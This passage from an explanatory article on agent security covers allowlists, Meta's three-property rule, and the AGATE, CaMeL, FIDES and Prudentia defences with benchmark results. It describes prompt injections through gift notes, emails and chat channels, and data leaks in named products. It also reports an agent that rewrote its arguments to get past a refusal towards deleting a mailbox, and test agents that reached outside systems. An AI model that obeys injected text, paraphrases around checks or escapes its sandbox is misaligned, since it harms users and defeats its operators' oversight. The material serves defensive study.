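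When a task needs all three properties, the rule relies mainly on human approval. Meta itself warns that users may confirm a request blindly. Testers in Anthropic's experiment let most of the dangerous commands through, which suggests that this is common.

### Counting properties instead of tools

A single tool can have all three properties that are dangerous in combination, so an agent with only one or two tools is not necessarily safe. Willison's example is GitHub's official Model Context Protocol server, which a user adds to an agent as one connection. Through it, the agent could read public bug reports that anyone can write, access private projects, and publish proposed code changes containing what it found in those projects.

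The table applies Meta's properties to some of the tools discussed so far.

| Tool | Takes in untrusted text | Reaches private data or sensitive systems | Changes things or communicates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help-page search | No, if only staff write the pages | No | No |
| Order lookup | Yes, in gift notes | Yes | No |
| Refunds up to $50 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Email account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
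| Browser with the user's logins | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shell on a laptop with internet access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interpreter in an empty container, offline | Only what the model passes in | No | Only inside the container |

A single shell, browser or email account can fill all three columns, while twenty tools that look up public train times leave the last two columns empty if they can contact only the timetable service. So the number of tools on an allowlist is a poor guide to its risk. The last two tools in the table can both run any program, but they have very different properties because their authority differs.

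The shop's original assistant has only three narrow tools, but it has all three properties too. It reads gift notes and customers' messages, looks up private orders, and issues refunds. Its replies also count as outside communication, because the customer could be the attacker. Under Meta's rule, a person would have to approve its refunds. The shop might reasonably decide that approval isn't worth the trouble if the separate service caps refunds at $50 per order and the lookup tool shows only the logged-in customer's orders. The rule depends only on whether each property is present, so limiting the possible loss doesn't change what it requires.

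Counting by session can also miss injected text that an agent has saved in a file or in its long-term memory, as in the attack on the ChatGPT app. A later session that treats the saved text as trusted will seem to have only two properties, even though the text came from an attacker.

### Tracking authority and data across calls

AGATE, the system that Zhang and colleagues describe, carries information from one call to the next so that the harness can check each call in the context of earlier ones. It keeps separate records of who authorised an action and where the data in it came from. Permission to use a tool doesn't cover every use of it, and a model that may read a value isn't necessarily allowed to send it somewhere.

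The operator, such as the company that runs the agent, sets the basic permissions outside the conversation. When a person approves a call, AGATE ties the approval to the exact arguments, so the model needs a new approval if it changes the recipient. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses. A claim in a document that the user has already agreed does not count as approval, because only the harness can report one.

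AGATE tracks data by storing fingerprints of 12-character stretches of text from the files and web pages the agent reads. When a later call would send something across a protected boundary, AGATE compares the outgoing text with those fingerprints and applies the operator's rules about which data may go where. It does this without using a language model. In the DNS example, it could recognise the key as text from a local file and refuse the update.

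The researchers also collected 153 records of attacks they had run on agents. Of these, 76 come from reported incidents and earlier studies, 49 test different ways of presenting an attack, and 28 fill gaps in coverage. The total is not a count of attacks that AGATE stopped, because not all of the attacks succeeded, some consist of a single step, and the researchers ran many of them without AGATE to see what unprotected agents would do.

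In the unprotected runs, agents carried out 26.1% of the attacks when the text revealed the harmful purpose and 44.2% when the attack used routine wording. This supports the concern about harmless-looking steps, but the two groups contained different tasks and the researchers judged them differently, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

The main test of the defence used 12 business tasks, including refunds and mailbox clean-ups, with three versions of the operator's tool list. The table shows how often AGATE refused a call.

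| Tools on the list | Refused for lack of authorisation | Refused because of the data or file path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 tools for every task | 5 | 23 |
| Only the tools each task needs | 5 | 16 |
| None | 11 | 8 |

The long list permitted nearly every tool, so most refusals came from the data checks. Zhang and colleagues warn that they counted refusals, not prevented attacks. They also didn't measure whether the agent could still do useful work with the empty list.

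In an earlier comparison, the targeted business calls appeared in all 12 tasks on a harness where AGATE could only record events, but in only 2 of the 12 on one where it could block them. This is weaker evidence for blocking than it looks, because an instruction that carried the test material reached only the first harness, so the test may have been easier on the second.

In one of those two cases, AGATE refused a request that led towards deleting a mailbox, but the model then rewrote the arguments, and the new request reached a simulated deletion tool. This exposed a weakness in text matching, which works only while the text stays recognisable. Zhang and colleagues expect translation and paraphrase, which a model can do easily, to defeat it too.

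The checks also interfere with honest work. AGATE refused eight calls across 6 of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. Five refusals were for ordinary reuse of a file's contents, two came from misleading matches of file names, and one correctly applied the operator's rule. The researchers didn't report how many of these tasks failed, so the agents may still have finished them. But copying text is a large part of office work, and AGATE treats it the same whether the purpose is good or bad.

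In a separate deployment, the researchers restricted an agent's ability to execute commands, and the number of attacks that succeeded through reading rose from 3 to 8. They caution that they didn't compare the same attacks before and after, so the increase may not mean that attacks shifted from executing commands to reading. If they did shift, an evaluation that covered only the restricted tool would have shown an improvement.

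Zhang and colleagues want a defence to reach the same verdict on a harmful effect however an attacker divides it into steps. They call this decomposition invariance and say their experiments don't show that AGATE has it. A test would keep the effect and the rules fixed while varying the number and order of steps and the sessions in which they happen.

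## What an allowlist can guarantee, and on what conditions

The shop can promise that its support assistant won't delete the customer database, because no sequence of order lookups, help-page searches and refunds deletes anything. This promise doesn't depend on the model's training or instructions, and it holds even if an attacker takes over the model completely. An allowlist can support a guarantee like this under four conditions:

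1. Each listed tool has bounded effects, so somebody can say in advance the most that its calls could change or disclose.
2. Every path to those effects passes the check.
3. The agent can't change the check, tamper with the information behind it, or obtain the keys it protects.
4. Somebody has worked out what the tools can do together.

The products that leaked data or ran an attacker's code each failed to meet at least one of these conditions. Notion's search tool had unbounded effects because it also opened web addresses, and the permitted address through which Cowork leaked files had unbounded effects too. Claude Code's rules against reading a file left a path around the check, since a Python script could open the file itself. Amp could rewrite its own list of permitted commands, and in Cursor, injected text could change settings that approved commands relied on. Devin and ChatGPT Operator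 leaked data by combining actions that their makers had permitted individually. The version of the shop's interpreter that could read the refund key failed two conditions, because it obtained the key and then had a path to the payment company that avoided the $50 check.

Iyer and Babu say their changing allowlist works only if steps that copy text from emails or web pages can't authorise a risky tool, and if the harness refuses to run a hidden tool even when the model calls it by name.

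### A bound on refunds

Suppose the separate service that holds the shop's refund key refuses any refund above $50 and stops after 100 refunds in a day. The most the shop can lose through refunds in a day is then

$50 × 100 = $5,000.

This calculation doesn't depend on the model, so the figure is the same whether the model is careful, confused or hijacked.

A cap on the size of each refund does not limit the total loss unless the number of refunds is also limited. If the service checks only that each refund is at most $50, an attacker who requests *N* refunds can take up to $50 × *N*. At one refund per second, that is up to $4.32 million a day.

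The service also has to count correctly. If the counter resets at midnight, an attacker can request 100 refunds just before midnight and 100 just after, and take $10,000 in a few minutes. Counting over the previous 24 hours avoids this. If two requests arrive together and the service checks both before recording either, it may pay the 101st refund. A daily bound limits the total loss only if somebody notices the attack. One that goes unnoticed over a four-day holiday could cost $20,000.

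Even within the limit, all 100 refunds could go to the wrong people. The service could reduce the incentive for theft by refunding only the card used for the purchase, but customers could still get money they weren't owed. An attacker could also use up the day's refunds early in the morning, leaving none for customers who are owed one. Lowering the daily limit reduces the possible loss but makes the refunds easier to use up.

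The $5,000 figure also covers only refunds. It doesn't cover the harm from the assistant giving one customer's address to another, so the lookup tool needs its own limit.

### Five levels of privilege

The refund bound doesn't come from the list of tools, which only says that the assistant may issue refunds. It comes from limits on the calls. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a developer can narrow an agent's privilege:

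| Level | What the developer narrows | Example in the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | Which tools the model can see | No refund tool in a conversation about opening hours |
| Call | Whether the current step needs the tool | No refund before an order lookup |
| Argument | The object, recipient or amount | Only this customer's orders, and at most $50 |
| Data returned | How much of the result reaches the model | Delivery status without the home address |
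| Delegation | What a helper agent receives | A translation agent with no tools |

An ordinary tool allowlist controls only which tools an agent can call, not what data those tools return. Developers may overlook limits on data because returning less information doesn't look like a restriction on the agent's actions. Yet a hijacked model can't leak an address it never received, whatever other tools it has.

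At every level, a call that was appropriate as the first step of a task may be wrong as the fiftieth if the user has since changed her mind or the task has ended. Most access keys expire after a set period, which may be much shorter or longer than the task.

Surapani and colleagues also compare six places where a developer can put the check, from the software next to the model to the service that carries out the action. A check near the model can use more information about the task, but the agent may find another route to the resource. A check at the resource is harder to avoid but has less information to work with. For example, the shop's refund service can reliably count to 100, but it can't verify that the mug was broken. A developer may therefore want checks in both places.

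For information, the condition about combinations is the hardest to meet, because nobody has a way to add up what an agent has learned that is as simple as adding up refunds. A personal assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may work out a relationship that none of the four reveals by itself. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits an agent's total use of information to what its original task required.

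### From a loosely worded request to a policy

All five levels depend on somebody knowing what the task requires. The shop knows this because its assistant does the same small job every day. A general office assistant might be asked to "triage these tickets" without being told which tickets it may change, whom it may contact or when the job is finished. Somebody has to turn the request into precise permissions, and if the model does this itself, its mistakes become part of the policy.

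Online services currently let a user give an agent permission to read her files, but the permission typically doesn't record which files the task needs or what the agent may do with their contents. Surapani and colleagues describe PAuth, a system that tries to derive narrow permissions from parts of a request. They point out that a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated one may lead to broader permissions than the user intended.

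Follow-up requests make this harder because the agent may already have read untrusted text that could influence the new policy. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the harness could clear the agent's context and derive the policy again, which is secure but throws away the agent's work so far. They consider it an open problem how to update a policy safely while untrusted text remains in the context.

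People can also disagree about how risky a tool is, even when they have time to think. Iyer and Babu asked two annotators to rate the risk of tools, and the two disagreed about, for example, whether writing an email draft was risky at all, and whether moving a calendar event was high-risk if it could shift a legal deadline. The researchers settled such cases by taking the higher rating. This is a sensible default, but rating tools one at a time doesn't capture the risk of combining two tools that are harmless on their own.

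### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which an agent sends Bob a message about a meeting after finding his address in a chat channel. The work proceeds as follows:

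1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the chat messages, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tool that reads the channel.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks it for Bob's address.
4. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
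5. Before the message goes out, a policy function examines the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses it.

Suppose an attacker has posted instructions in the channel. The instructions can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never reads them. But they might cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL also tracks where data comes from. The address carries a tag showing that it came from an untrusted channel, and a policy can block messages to such an address. Similarly, in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of agents, an address that the quarantined model extracts from an untrusted email is still tagged as untrusted when it reaches the tool that sends email.

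Even when there is no attack and the channel contains Bob's real address, the strict policy blocks its use, so the user has to approve the address or supply it another way.

The protection has other limits, some of which Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, discuss. CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so it does nothing for someone who pastes in a prompt from an attacker. It also doesn't inspect the final answer, and a summary of a malicious document may repeat the document's instructions to a person who then follows them. Secrets can leak indirectly as well. If a plan repeats a harmless request a number of times that depends on a secret, someone who counts the requests learns the secret without ever receiving it. (Tallam and Miller work for a security company and propose additions to CaMeL.)

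CaMeL's policies judge each call when it is about to happen, so they don't naturally express a rule about a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the complete plan before any tool runs. Their software turns the plan into a finite set of states, with arrows for the possible next steps, and a standard program called a model checker examines every path. For an agent that can disconnect a computer from a company's network, one of their rules includes the condition

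A[¬isolate U confirm],

which means that on all paths (A), the agent doesn't isolate the computer until (U) it has called the tool that confirms which computer it is. If some path breaks a rule, the model checker returns that path, and the privileged model can use it to repair the plan.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out the check, because the plans use a restricted language and the check simplifies them further. It treats each loop as if it could end after any round, which keeps the number of states finite without hiding possible violations. This simplification may also make the check reject some safe plans, just as strict inspection of an interpreter's programs may reject some safe programs.

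### How FIDES lets the agent look at data

CaMeL's planner can't adapt the plan to what the tools return. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the agent decide its next step as it goes but restricts what it can do after it has read untrusted text.

FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label on both counts. Anything derived from untrusted text is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only the people on both lists may read a summary of the two:

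{Ana, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dan} = {Ben, Cara}.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event. The email tool returns untrusted text, so FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner model only the variable's name. The planner asks a separate model, which has no tools, whether the emails contain a meeting request. FIDES forces the answer to be true or false, and the planner reads it. If the answer is true, the planner has the separate model extract the details into a second variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading its contents.

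An attacker who wrote one of the emails can cause a false meeting or a wrong meeting time. But the planner has received only one bit of information from the attacker's text, which is too little to carry an instruction to forward the mailbox.

The planner can also read a variable in full, but this makes the planner's context untrusted, and FIDES then blocks actions that require a trusted context.

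FIDES enforces two basic policies, separately or together. An action with consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted data has influenced it, and information may go only to people allowed to read it. Developers can relax the first policy so that it covers, for example, a message's recipient but not its text. The policies stop data from flowing directly to the wrong place, but FIDES, like CaMeL, can still leak a little through the agent's choices, since somebody who can see which tools the agent calls may infer something about what it read. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that would prevent such leaks, but it would have ruled out too many ordinary tool calls.

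### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and a set of prompt injections. With GPT-4o as the model, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injected attacks. FIDES carried out none when it enforced its policies and 21 when it didn't, so hiding text in variables wasn't enough by itself. (These counts leave out cases that the researchers judged the benchmark had scored wrongly.)

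The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policy checks. But its completion rate is 16 to 46 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no protection, depending on the type of task.

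A better model recovers some of the loss. In the travel tasks, FIDES completed 68% with OpenAI's o1 and 41% with GPT-4o, which often confused variables or made unnecessary calls. Today's models are much stronger than either, so the table probably overstates this part of the loss. But many of the failures were intended. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is exactly what an attacker who could edit the file would need the agent to do. Even a stronger model can't complete such a task unless somebody vouches for the file or approves the action.

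Tallam and Miller report a completion rate of 67% for CaMeL on AgentDojo, but the rate can vary widely with the model. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences on several newer models, and CaMeL's completion rates without an attack differ by more than 25 percentage points between them.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to the usual way of measuring how much protection reduces an agent's performance. It requires the protected agent to finish without help, whereas many real agents without such protection ask a person to approve every consequential action. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed only 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia, the researchers' extension of FIDES.

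Prudentia does better than FIDES mainly because its planner receives the policies and can plan around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for text rather than approve actions one by one, so if an email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of the tasks with about 19 approvals in total, and FIDES completed 75.7% with about 37.

This is a fair correction for companies that would otherwise require approval for everything. It applies less to those that let agents act freely, because they would lose tasks their agents now complete. The results also depend on people approving legitimate actions and stopping malicious ones. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A careless answer is more dangerous when someone is vouching for text, because it turns everything in the email into trusted instructions.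 Fewer questions may make people more attentive, but Kolluri and colleagues didn't test this with real users.

Prudentia also stopped every attack in WASP, a benchmark for browser agents on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, without any approvals. Between 14.6% and 61.1% of the attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, depending on the model and the site. But WASP is an easier test than shopping or research would be, because the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and the agent never had to read untrusted text to decide what to do.

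### Why these systems need narrow tools

CaMeL and FIDES can check a plan only if it is clear what each step does. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, a key assumption of both designs is that tools have clear meanings. A policy for a tool that sends messages can refer to the message's recipient and text, but a shell tool takes a single piece of text that could contain any command.

FIDES needs somebody to specify which stored data each tool may read and which it may change. After a call, it gives everything the tool may have changed a label at least as strict as the labels on everything the tool may have read. Both lists are short for the refund tool, but for a shell the only safe choice is to list everything its process can touch. FIDES would then have to treat every file the shell can write as untrusted after a single command with untrusted input, and as secret after a single command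 that could read a secret. The labels would still be correct, but enforcing them would block nearly everything.

A developer could avoid this by running each command in a fresh sandbox that contains only the files for that step. The sandbox would set the limits that the shell lacks, and FIDES could treat the shell and sandbox together as one tool with known inputs and outputs.

Tracking data flow therefore doesn't make an allowlist safe if the list includes an unconfined general tool. It does help with narrow tools. For example, if a list permits both reading and sending mail, tracking can stop an attacker from sending out what was read.

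### When the boundary fails

All of these guarantees limit the damage only if the check works, and the check is software, which has flaws. Rashidi describes a flaw, since repaired, in a program that runs many containers. It let a specially made container reach the host computer's files. An agent's sandbox built on the same program inherits such flaws.

The hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin added a category for coding agents in 2026. Entrants had to cross a security boundary through ordinary use of the product. Attacks that only changed a model's answers didn't count, nor did attacks in modes that skip permissions. Entrants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. These results don't measure how often attackers exploit such flaws in practice, because the contest offers prizes for finding them.

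In 2026, several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems. This can happen because someone misconfigured the test and the boundary wasn't where the testers thought it was, or because the agent got through a boundary that was in place. Better isolation software would do little about a misconfiguration, so someone needs to try the forbidden connection before the agent starts. It is more worrying when an agent gets through a boundary that was in place, because the testers may have done everything right.

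A developer can prepare for both by asking what the agent could reach if the boundary disappeared. An agent that escapes its sandbox gains little if the machine holds no keys and has no route to the company's other systems. On a programmer's laptop, one flaw in the sandbox exposes everything the programmer's account can reach.

### General tools inside a boundary, or narrow tools only

A developer who accepts all this still has to choose between a shell in a strong sandbox and a set of narrow tools with no shell.

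One argument for the shell is that it gets more done. Nobody can predict every command a programming agent will need, and the experiments with shell-only agents suggest that specialised tools now add little. The shell is also easier to analyse in one respect, because it can already do everything its process is permitted to do, so the developer can assume the worst and review only the boundary around that process. With narrow tools, every addition needs a new review, and a list that grows one tool at a time may become as powerful as a shell without anyone noticing.

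The case for narrow tools is that a sandbox controls the wrong things for many jobs. It can keep a process away from a file or an internet address, but as Surapani and colleagues point out, it can't determine whether sending a particular email is part of the user's task. Nor can it limit refunds to $5,000 a day, which takes a narrow service that counts them. A failure in a narrow tool also usually does less damage. A bug in the help-page search exposes whatever that search can reach, which should be very little, while a flaw in the sandbox around a shell can give an attacker a working shell outside it.

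There is little direct evidence on whether isolation or access control is safer. Rashidi's survey found that researchers almost never compare the two on the same benchmark. The papers it covers also assume that whoever writes the policy gets it right, which matters for both approaches.

Most agents should probably have both, with the general tool inside the boundary and a narrow tool at each point where something leaves it. The shop's website agent can have a shell in a sandbox that contains a copy of the project and made-up orders, but no keys. It can change anything in the copy. To change the real website, it has to submit its work through a tool that can only propose changes, and the developer reviews each proposal before she publishes it. Her review is then the weak point, but she reviews finished work once instead of approving fifty commands.

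The support assistant needs only its three narrow tools and an offline interpreter in an empty container, where the worst a program can do is produce a wrong total.

An assistant that manages somebody's mailbox fits this pattern much less well, because it needs the real account and can't be confined to an empty container. Giving it separate, narrow tools for reading and sending mail helps. So does tracking data between those tools, as CaMeL and FIDES do, if the user can accept that some tasks will fail. Otherwise she has to check outgoing messages herself, or give the assistant only the part of the mailbox that she could tolerate being made public.
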